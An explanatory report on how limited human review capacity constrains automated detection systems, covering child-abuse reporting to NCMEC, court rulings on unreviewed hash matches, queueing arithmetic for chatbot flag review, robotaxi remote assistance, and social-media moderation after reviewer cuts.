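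Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has confirmed as abuse, such as a photograph taken yesterday or a picture an AI model has just generated. The IWF, a British charity that searches for abuse images online, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

For new images, companies rely on classifiers. Someone may then have to judge whether the person in a flagged picture is a child or a young-looking adult, or whether a picture of a naked toddler shows abuse or an ordinary family bath. Once analysts confirm a generated image, its hash can go on a list like any other, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to an NCMEC list of this kind. But an offender with an image generator can make a thousand new pictures, and the list would not contain their hashes.

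In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier, free to approved organisations. In a test on images that users had uploaded, the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Reviewers would have about half as many images to check, and the share of those that show abuse would be about 1.9 times as high.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from companies that were early users of OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, and some of fal's other 28% may have been abuse images that were already known. Even so, if both companies had sent every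 flag straight to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), many of the reports would probably have concerned material that their own staff would have dismissed or treated as minor.

OpenAI seems to agree that a score alone isn't enough. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation can get the classifier only if it has a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC.

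The classifier also works less well on images of Black people. Its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers don't publish model cards and their classifiers may be no better.

### What the totals count

OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to the WIRED story *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. It sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a further increase of 69%. User growth can't explain the 79-fold rise between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has said that it expanded its capacity to review reports, so at least part of the increase probably reflects more work by its staff rather than more abuse. A company with weak detection and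 few reviewers would send fewer reports and might look safer.

The totals also count some material more than once. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, and it sends NCMEC supplementary reports when it has more information about an especially serious case, such as ongoing abuse of a child.

A recent change may make future totals harder to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI has said its child safety team reports all abuse material, including requests for it, and immediately bans the accounts involved. Under the warnings it announced in November 2026, a user who tries to find such material gets a 24-hour pause and information about where to get help. Repeated attempts may lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. If OpenAI now warns some users it would previously have reported, the total could fall even if abuse does not.

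Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 15,079 child abuse reports for the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Another 193 concern grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

If Anthropic's reviewers all left, the hash-match reports could continue much as before, though the hash list would slowly become less useful unless people elsewhere kept confirming new images. Anthropic would have to either send the classifier's hits unchecked or not send them. The loss of reviewers would probably affect the 193 other cases most, because grooming can be hard to recognise without reading a conversation in context.

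Neither company publishes how many of its reports a person checked before sending them. That number should be easy to produce, since Google, for example, states in each report whether an employee opened the file.

### Why it matters in court that someone looked

In June 2015 Google's software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account to known abuse images and reported him automatically. Nobody at Google or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened the attachments. An investigator in San Diego then opened them without a warrant and used detailed descriptions of them to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Officers found thousands more images on a thumb drive. In *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the investigator's search was unconstitutional and threw out Wilson's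 conviction.

The ruling applies the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already examined something, police may examine it to the same extent without a warrant, but they can't go further. Google's employees had once viewed images with the same hashes as Wilson's files, but they had never viewed the files themselves. The company's report described the files only by category, as showing a sex act involving a young child. Berzon compared this to an earlier case in which the FBI needed a warrant to watch obscene films even though the labels on their boxes described the contents.

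A California state court had approved the search of the same four images, and the federal appeals courts are split. The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth in *United States v. Lowers*, which it heard in December 2025. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have held that a hash match can be enough for police to open the file without a warrant. Whether police need a warrant therefore depends on where the case arises.

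In *Lowers*, Google's software matched 156 files, and a Google employee opened 31 of them. A detective in Virginia later opened, without a warrant, at least three files that no Google employee had opened. The court held that this was unlawful but let the conviction stand, because the evidence behind it was found months later through several other steps.

These rulings affect what police can do with fully automated reports, but none of them stops companies from sending them. After *Lowers*, Lexipol advised officers that a match may help to justify a warrant but can't replace one. San Diego's investigators now get a warrant before they open a file that the company hasn't viewed.

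Police need evidence to get a warrant. The appeals court in *Wilson* agreed that the warrant application for Wilson's email account would have failed without the descriptions of the images, although more information about Google's screening might have been enough. In some parts of the country, police who receive an automated report with little detail may therefore need a warrant to open the file but lack the information to get one. A company employee could solve both problems by opening the image and describing it in the report.

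The employee's check probably matters even more when a classifier has found a new image. The argument for letting police open a matched file is that someone at the company has already seen the same picture. That argument would be hard to extend to an image nobody has seen, though none of these cases tested it.

### A million reports that nobody could use

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports related to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, which had been scanning training data for its models. Bloomberg found that all 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of the year were hash matches to known images and that none involved AI-generated material, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and for months journalists and politicians took the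 total as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images.

The reports included neither the image nor its hash. Amazon also said it had deliberately used a loose setting, which produced a high percentage of false matches. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, thinks it likely that no person filtered out the false matches. NCMEC told US Senator Charles Grassley that none of Amazon AI Services' reports in 2025 were actionable, according to The Washington Times (2026).

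One person working full time could have checked the 1.1 million matched images in roughly a year and a half, or about 3,100 hours, at ten seconds per image. The ten-second figure is invented but plausible for spotting an obvious mistake. However, this review would have fixed only the false matches. Police also needed to know who was involved or where the image came from, and an employee can't tell that by looking at a picture.

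Amazon was an extreme case, but other companies' reports also lacked information. Of the more than 400,000 other AI-related reports in 2025, over 200,000 didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved. For more than 10% of reports across the whole industry, NCMEC couldn't work out where the offence had happened, so it couldn't send them to a local police force. At 12 companies, more than half of the reports had this problem. The 12 included xAI and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, but not OpenAI.

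Police have made similar complaints about Meta. In the Guardian's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*, officers from the American task forces on internet crimes against children described a growing volume of poor tips from Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Some tips described nothing criminal. Others suggested a real crime, but the images or messages that officers needed were missing or blacked out. Those investigations couldn't go forward, even though Meta may well have identified the right user.

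NCMEC can't always review the files that a company hasn't. In *Wilson* its staff opened none of the files, and in *Lowers* they opened only the 31 that Google's employee had already viewed. The work then passes to the police, who may need a warrant and often have a backlog. The *Lowers* report waited about half a year at a sheriff's office before anyone examined it, and the suspect's internet address turned out to be in another city.

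Delay matters most when a child is in danger now. NCMEC identified about 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, or one in every 400. It finds them through alerts from companies, its own automated alerts and staff who read chats and open files, and useless reports make them harder to find.

### The case for reporting too much

Amazon defends its over-reporting as a way to avoid missing anything. This is persuasive for a single doubtful image, because an unnecessary report takes an analyst a few minutes, while a missed one may leave a child with an abuser. The law also encourages over-reporting. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to make a required report faces a fine. Companies can face legal claims over reckless reporting, but there is no comparable fine for a report that is merely useless. Since 2024 the duty to report has covered online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse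 images, which is partly why reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323% in 2025.

The defence is weaker for a million reports. US law doesn't require companies to search for abuse images, and they must report an apparent offence only once they have actual knowledge of it. A match probably doesn't amount to knowledge if the company has chosen a setting that it expects to be wrong much of the time. Sending more reports also doesn't ensure that fewer children are missed, because the few minutes an analyst spends on a report might have gone to one of the 53,000 urgent cases.

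A company can send far too many reports and still put far too little information in each, as Amazon did. Grassley's inquiry faulted some companies for sending investigators large numbers of innocent pictures and others for flagging abuse without saying who was responsible or where it happened.

NCMEC is rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detail, but it told Pfefferkorn that the reports will only be as good as the information companies choose to give. In the first months of 2026, it saw reports from Amazon AI Services, xAI and the dating app Grindr improve significantly, and more of them led to something that police or web hosts could act on. The speed of this improvement suggests that the companies already had much of the missing information.

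## The arithmetic of a review queue

NCMEC's analysts and a chatbot company's reviewers both spend some minutes on each case, and the number of cases can grow much faster than the number of people reviewing them. Arithmetic can show when a review team will fall behind and what the company gives up when it does.

### Cases in and decisions out

In an average week, reviewers receive

cases per week = weekly users × flag rate

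where the flag rate is the share of users whom the software flags in a week. They can decide

capacity = reviewers × productive hours per week / hours per case

Capacity has to exceed the number of cases with some room to spare, because flags don't arrive at even intervals. Take a single reviewer who needs ten minutes per case on average and so can decide six an hour. If 4.8 cases arrive per hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. But sometimes three cases arrive together, or a hard one takes 40 minutes while others pile up behind it. If cases arrive at random and most are quick but a few are very long (strictly, if reading times follow an exponential distribution), then

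average time to a decision = 1 / (capacity rate − arrival rate)

If 4.8 cases arrive an hour and a reviewer takes ten minutes on average to read each one, the average time from arrival to the end of review is 1 / (6 − 4.8) hours, or 50 minutes. If arrivals rise to 5.7 an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average rises to 3 hours 20 minutes, four times as long. When the reviewer is busy 99% of the time, it is nearly 17 hours.

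Large teams do much better, because when many people share one queue, somebody is usually about to finish a case. With 95 reviewers, each busy 95% of the time, a new case would wait only about a minute on average before someone opened it. A big company can therefore keep its reviewers very busy without long delays, as long as they can handle slightly more cases than arrive.

A review team of any size falls behind when cases arrive faster than it can review them. If arrivals exceed capacity by 10%, the backlog grows by a tenth of a week's work every week. After ten weeks, a new case waits a week for review, and the wait keeps growing.

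A team with enough hours to review a month's cases can also fall days behind after a weekend surge in cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limit how many cases each expert can handle in a short period, such as a working day, because balancing work over a month is not the same as balancing it daily.

### A chatbot with 900 million users

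This example starts from the 900 million ChatGPT users that Cox reported. The other assumptions are illustrative.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Weekly users | 900 million |
| Users who pose a real threat in a given week | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Recall | 90% |
| Harmless users wrongly flagged in a given week | 1 in 10,000 |
| Time per case | 10 minutes |
| Productive hours per reviewer | 30 a week |

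Thirty hours is a little below what some companies report for similar work. Aurora and six other self-driving vehicle companies (2026) answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. At one of them, May Mobility, these staff get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. They are active for just under seven hours a shift, or about 35 hours over five shifts. Holidays, illness and training would lower the average.

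On these assumptions, 900 users pose a real threat each week. The software flags 810 of them and misses 90. It also flags about 90,000 harmless users, so reviewers receive about 90,800 cases, with about 111 false alarms for every real threat.

Reading all of these cases would take 15,135 hours a week, the work of about 505 people if they were never idle on shift. If reviewers were busy 95% of the time, the company would need about 531, with roughly 95 on duty at any moment. The Pulitzer Center described OpenAI's actual team as tiny.

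### Which assumption matters most

The whole calculation fits in one line:

reviewers = *U* × [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*] × *t* / *H*

*U* is the number of weekly users, *b* the base rate of real threats, *r* the recall, *f* the false-flag rate, *t* the hours per case and *H* the productive hours per reviewer. The table changes one assumption at a time, rounds up to whole people and again allows no slack.

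| Change | Flags per week | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90,810 | 505 |
| Twice as many users | 181,620 | 1,009 |
| Real threats twice as common | 91,620 | 509 |
| Recall of 99% | 90,891 | 505 |
| False-flag rate of 1 in 1,000 | 900,810 | 5,005 |
| False-flag rate of 1 in 100,000 | 9,810 | 55 |
| 20 minutes per case | 90,810 | 1,009 |
| 25 productive hours per week | 90,810 | 606 |

Doubling the users, the reading time or the false-flag rate roughly doubles the staff. The false-flag rate still matters most, because it could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than assumed here, and reading time can't vary that much. The company's engineers can also change it. With a classifier that raised a tenth of the false flags, this company would need about 450 fewer reviewers.

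Real threats make up less than 1% of the cases, so their number hardly affects staffing. A large review team is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has many dangerous users.

If the false-flag rate stayed the same, raising recall from 90% to 99% would find 81 more real threats a week and take less than half of one reviewer's time. But the easiest way to raise recall is to lower the classifier's threshold. If that doubled the false-flag rate, finding those 81 threats would take about 500 more reviewers, or six for each additional threat found per week.

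The company could also save time by not reading every case in full. If reviewers could dismiss nine in ten of the false flags after a one-minute look, and gave everything else the full ten minutes, the work would fall to about 2,985 hours, or 100 reviewers. That assumes they never dismiss a real threat after a one-minute look, which is optimistic when they are hurrying.

### What to do with half the reviewers

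Suppose the company has only 265 reviewers, about half of what it needs. They could decide 47,700 cases a week at full capacity, but the company plans on 45,000 to keep waits short. It then needs another way to handle the remaining 45,810.

The company can raise the threshold so that the software flags only the 45,000 users with the highest scores. If this lowers recall from 90% to 80%, the company misses 180 real threats a week instead of 90.

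Reading a random 45,000 of the original flags is much worse. Reviewers would see about 401 of the 810 real threats, and the other 409 would expire unread. Random sampling ignores the scores, which are the only information the company has about an unread case. But it can reveal threats the company is missing among low-scoring cases, so setting aside a few hundred reviews a week for a random sample would be sensible.

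The company could instead automatically ban the users its reviewers don't reach. This would act against the remaining 409 real threats, but it would also ban about 45,400 harmless people a week, or 111 for each dangerous one. At that ratio, a temporary limit on an account might be tolerable, but sending the police would not be.

The company could also let cases wait. With reviewers working at full capacity, the backlog would grow by about 43,000 cases a week, and after ten weeks a new case would wait about nine weeks for a decision. No case would officially lapse, but an attack planned for a few days later would happen before a reviewer read the case.

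| Response | Real threats missed per week, out of 900 | Harmless users banned unread per week | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team of 531 | 90 | 0 | Minutes |
| Raise the threshold | 180 | 0 | Minutes |
| Read a random sample | 499 | 0 | Minutes |
| Ban without review | 90 | About 45,400 | Minutes |
| Let cases wait | 90, plus any attacks that happen during the wait | 0 | Grows by nearly a week every week |

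Letting cases wait often turns into one of the other responses, without any change to the written policy. If reviewers start with the newest cases, many older ones never get reviewed, which has much the same effect as sampling. If they start with the highest scores, the low-scoring cases never get read, and the company has raised its threshold without deciding to.

### Letting the backlog set the threshold

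Computer scientists study how an AI system should decide when to pass a case to a person, a problem they call "learning to defer". Much of the earlier work assigned a fixed penalty to each human review, but with a limited team, sending a case to a reviewer also delays every case behind it.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models the delay in human review on a social media platform. Platforms often use two fixed thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the higher one, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. When few posts arrive, reviewers have time left over that they could spend on some of the posts outside the middle band, and when many arrive, they get more than they can handle. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm a review would prevent, suitably weighted, is greater than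 a penalty for the added delay, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

Their rule also chooses different posts than a fixed band does. A fixed band selects posts whose average score is borderline, but a person may add more where there is a wide spread around the average. For example, conversations that look like crime fiction may be harmless almost every time but extremely serious once in a while. Their average score would be low, yet a reviewer would still be more useful there than on a batch of mildly rude messages that all score close to the line.

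Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a language model that can either give its own answer or pass the question to an expert. The system should defer when

*c* × (1 − *h*) > *M*

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, *h* is the chance that the model's answer is right and *M* is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue. *M* rises with the backlog, so the best rule passes on fewer cases as the queue gets longer.

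Their experiments used a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 for each round a question spent in the queue. If experts could answer at once, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. When experts had only a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round, the cut-off never rose above about 69%, even with an empty queue, and it fell as questions piled up. When review was slow, rules that took account of the queue generally beat those that ignored it by a wide margin.

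A second difficulty, which also applies to flagged chats, is that the system gets feedback on whether it was right only when an expert checks. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of question, it stops sending those questions for review, and the mistake goes undetected. Saketos and colleagues addressed this by making the system assume the worst about any kind of case that experts have rarely checked, so that it keeps sending those cases for review until it has enough evidence.

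The danger of trusting a model's confidence was clearest on medical exam questions. The researchers had two small language models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. When all 20 agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that used this confidence without correcting it had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the researchers' best learning method.

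Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right and that every wrong answer does equal harm, but real reviewers make mistakes, and a missed threat can lead to several deaths. The central result should still hold, because it depends only on reviewers' time being scarce. But a company that applied it to threats would need to weight each kind of error separately, which would require assigning a numerical value to a life.

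### When use doubles and staff grow by a fifth

If a chatbot's volume doubles every year and its review team grows by 20%, the share of activity that people can read changes each year by a factor of

1.2 / 2 = 0.6

It has to fall by 40% a year if the time per case stays the same. After three years it is 22% of what it was, and after five years about 8%.

In the example with 900 million users, a company that was keeping up at the start could absorb this by improving its classifier. The false-flag rate would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,000 after one year and 1 in 144,000 after five. That is demanding but not absurd, given how quickly language models have improved. If the classifier didn't improve, the company would have to use one of the four responses to overload.

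If real threats also doubled every year, they alone would fill the reviewers' time after a little over nine years, even with a perfect classifier. New users couldn't sustain that growth, since three doublings would take 900 million users to 7.2 billion, nearly everyone alive. Later growth would have to come from people using the chatbot more. Someone who sends twice as many messages gives the software twice as many chances to raise a false alarm, without being twice as likely to plan an attack.

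A fall in the share of conversations that people review could mean that the software has stopped sending them harmless ones, or that the company has stopped looking at doubtful ones. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of about 15,000 Facebook reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Almost nobody would want people to read all of those posts.

### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

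Robotaxi companies face similar arithmetic. When one of Waymo's driverless taxis encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026. The company had about 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

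With 70 agents on duty at all times, there are about 43 vehicles for each agent. Together the agents work 11,760 hours a week, so each ride could have had at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time on average. The 505 reviewers at the chatbot company in the example would spend about 0.06 seconds a week on each user.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, dated the same day, the agents answer questions, check whether a car is occupied or clean, and suggest routes around obstacles. They don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. The car can reject a suggestion, and it usually resolves the problem before an agent replies. Agents take seconds to answer on average. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. That team also has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of the letter Waymo had used it only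 in training.

Tesla gives its staff more power. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially as its software improved, so its need for agents grows more slowly than its mileage. A falling false-flag rate slows the growth in demand for reviewers in the same way. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company was providing more than half a million trips a week by November 2026. If it still had 70 agents on duty, the most time they could give each trip would have fallen from 1.8 minutes to 1.4. That could indicate better software or overstretched staff, depending on how many requests the cars now make, which Waymo treats as a trade secret.

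### What the critics object to

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, lists as its first complaint that all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. The objection is strong, because without the number of requests nobody outside the companies can calculate how busy the agents are or how close they are to falling behind. Motional came closest to an answer but gave only proportions. Help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which could happen whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

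The report also criticises Waymo for keeping about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. It points out that the median one-way delay for messages between a car and an overseas agent is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could be dangerous in remote driving, but it matters much less for a question that takes seconds to answer. A one-minute wait for a free agent would add 600 times as much delay.

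A more serious objection is that cars can act on bad advice. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped near a bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is no evidence against overseas staff, but it does show a limit of Waymo's safeguard. A car can reject a route that would hit something, but it has little basis for rejecting an agent's answer about something its software is uncertain about.

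Cars can also fail to request human help. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of the company's vehicles drove into a construction closure on US 101. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it, so more agents wouldn't prevent this kind of failure.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators, according to his office.

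### When every car asks at once

The queueing formula assumes that cases arrive independently. That assumption failed on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but also sent a spike of requests that created a backlog. Some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

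Waymo responded to overload in several ways within a few days. At first, requests waited. Then the company paused its service, which stopped new requests. Afterwards it began changing the software to give cars more information about power cuts, so that they would proceed "more decisively". This raised the threshold for asking a person. Waymo had set the old threshold when it was much smaller, and said it was adjusting its confirmation rules to match its current scale.

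Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo could cope with an earthquake. Koopman is right about the staffing problem, but hiring enough agents for the worst day of the decade would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Changing which situations the cars refer to agents is probably cheaper, provided the cars are right when they proceed without review.

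The order in which agents answered may have mattered too. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. A similar problem could arise in reviewing flagged chats if several users were planning something together and their cases went to different reviewers.

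A chatbot's flags can also surge all at once. After a widely reported shooting, many users might discuss the same weapon and the same school on the same evening, and a classifier could flag thousands of their conversations. Some driverless-vehicle companies have plans for surges. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to pull over safely if nobody answers. A chatbot company could limit new conversations as Zoox limits robotaxis, though this would greatly inconvenience ordinary users. But it has no equivalent of pulling over, because a person planning an attack can carry on while the flag goes unread.

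A California bill, SB 1246, would make companies plan for peak demand rather than average demand. According to CalMatters, it would require makers of autonomous vehicles to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). In San Francisco, that capacity would have helped only if there had also been enough people to answer.

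## What happened when social media platforms had fewer reviewers

Waymo's remote staff fell behind for a day, whereas YouTube and Facebook lost much of their review capacity for months in 2020, when the covid-19 pandemic led them to send content reviewers home. Both companies kept publishing quarterly figures, so this period is the closest thing to an experiment on what reviewers contribute. The effect of losing reviewers is hard to isolate, though, because the pandemic probably changed what people posted and both companies were adjusting their software at the same time.

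### YouTube removed more videos

On YouTube, software usually flags a video and a reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers find every quarter that millions of flagged videos don't break the rules. When it had far fewer reviewers, YouTube let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted more wrongful removals in order to miss fewer videos that broke the rules.

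| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% |

Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video, reported the 2019 figures. The 2020 figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020). The last row comes from Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*.

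YouTube's removals rose by 87% in the spring of 2020, although the company described the increase in a post as "more than double". The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about a quarter to half, which suggests that the software was making more mistakes as well as finding more violations.

It is harder to say how many removals were wrong. YouTube reversed 161,000, but users appealed fewer than 3% of all removals. As with Anthropic's bans, the appealed cases aren't typical, so we can't assume that half of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. However, removals rose by 5.3 million in a quarter when reviewers could check fewer flagged videos. Reviewers normally cleared millions, so a large part of the increase may have been videos that a person would have left up.

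YouTube limited the damage by assigning extra resources to appeals and by not issuing strikes (penalties that count against a creator) for unreviewed removals unless it was very confident. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views, and the BBC reported that about three-quarters had ten or fewer.

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. According to Tubefilter, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the machines couldn't be as precise as people.

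### Facebook acted on less self-harm content

Some of Facebook's figures, which also cover Instagram, rose and others fell. The table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on, for example by removing them.

| Type of content | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm (Instagram) | 1.3 million | 277,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation (Instagram) | About 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
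| Child nudity and sexual exploitation (Facebook) | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content (Facebook) | 25.4 million | 15 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech (Facebook) | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to review content involving self-harm and child exploitation. Their decisions also improved the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. One reviewer's decision could therefore lead to many removals, which may be why the amount of self-harm content Instagram acted on fell by as much as 79%.

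Removals of hate speech rose instead because Facebook had just extended its automated detection to more languages. The software could find more hate speech and often remove it without human review.

How the companies handled flagged content that no one had reviewed explains much of the difference between them. YouTube let software act on videos that a person would normally have checked, and removals went up. Facebook took less action where it still required a person's decision and nobody was available to make it.

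The fall in action on self-harm content is better evidence of the effect of losing reviewers on Instagram than on Facebook. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of self-harm content in late 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and then 911,000. Most of that decline came in the first quarter, when reviewers were at work until March, so something else must have caused much of it. On Instagram, the number dropped after the reviewers went home and recovered as they returned.

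Enforcement recovered before the review team was back to full strength. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, wrote that review capacity was still reduced, but that Facebook had its reviewers handle the most sensitive content first, including self-harm. Better software also helped. A smaller team can apparently do much of the important work if the company chooses its cases well.

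None of these counts measures how much harm users saw. Facebook said that it had still dealt with the worst self-harm content, in which case a 79% fall in action would overstate the damage. The best check would have been prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. But the shortage of reviewers had also affected Facebook's ability to measure prevalence, according to a note in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and it published no figure that quarter for violent content or adult nudity.

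### When nobody could appeal

Facebook also stopped offering many appeals. Users could say they disagreed, but the company warned them it probably wouldn't look at the content again. According to the EFF, an American digital rights group, Instagram recorded no appeals at all in the second quarter of 2020.

In the child nudity and exploitation category, Instagram restored about 16,200 posts after appeals in the first quarter, but only 10 in the second. It removed about half as many posts in the second quarter, so if it made mistakes at the same rate, roughly 8,000 people who would have won an appeal never got one. The number of reversals alone is a misleading measure of how often Instagram made mistakes.

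Facebook still corrected some errors without user appeals, restoring 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, about 6% of the category's total. Companies can find mistakes in bulk when the software makes the same one repeatedly. They are less likely to find a single odd case, such as a video documenting a war crime, unless the person who posted it can complain.

### TikTok's smaller team

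The reviewers who were away in 2020 came back, but more recent cuts look permanent. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026). Over the same period, its EU audience grew from 150 million users (TikTok's *Digital Services Act*, 2024) to 189 million. The number of users per moderator therefore rose from about 24,000 to about 51,000.

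In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million pieces of content in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. The other 6.1 million or so removals involved a person, which works out to 1,640 per moderator over six months, or around 13 per working day. That is too few to fill a moderator's day, so moderators must spend most of their time on other work, such as appeals, user reports and flagged videos that they decide to leave up. The 94.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that people do only 5.9% of the moderation.

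The total number of removals is also a poor guide to the trend, because what gets counted can change. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, and the next report had 112 million. Global Dating Insights noted that the larger figure included comments for the first time.

### Two and a half million wrongful removals

For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that software had made 93.8% of the removals without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", as Social Media Today quoted it. The implied number of wrongful removals is

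112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

or nearly 14,000 a day. A decision that is right 97.6% of the time sounds very reliable, and for a single video it is. At this volume, the errors would still be far too many for 3,700 moderators to find by rereading everything.

Even the 2.5 million may be too low. In its first report under the EU rules, TikTok (2023) judged its automated removals by the results of user appeals. If the company still does this and treats removals that nobody appealed as correct, the figure leaves out any mistakes that users didn't challenge.

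TikTok's accuracy figures are only weak evidence that its staff cuts did harm. It reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, so its error rate seems to have risen from 0.8% to 2.4% after the cuts. But the earlier figure covered TikTok's moderation systems in general, while the later one covered only automated decisions, in a period when the total also included comments. A short comment can be harder to judge than a video because its meaning often depends on what it is replying to.

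The more serious limitation is that the 97.6% accuracy figure covers only content that TikTok removed (precision), so it would be the same however many violations the software missed (recall). The roughly 102.5 million correct automated removals would be about 85% of all violations if users posted 120 million in those six months, but only about a fifth if they posted 500 million.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok says that of the content it removed, it took down 96.3% before any user reported it. That percentage excludes violations that neither the software nor any user noticed, because TikTok never removed them.

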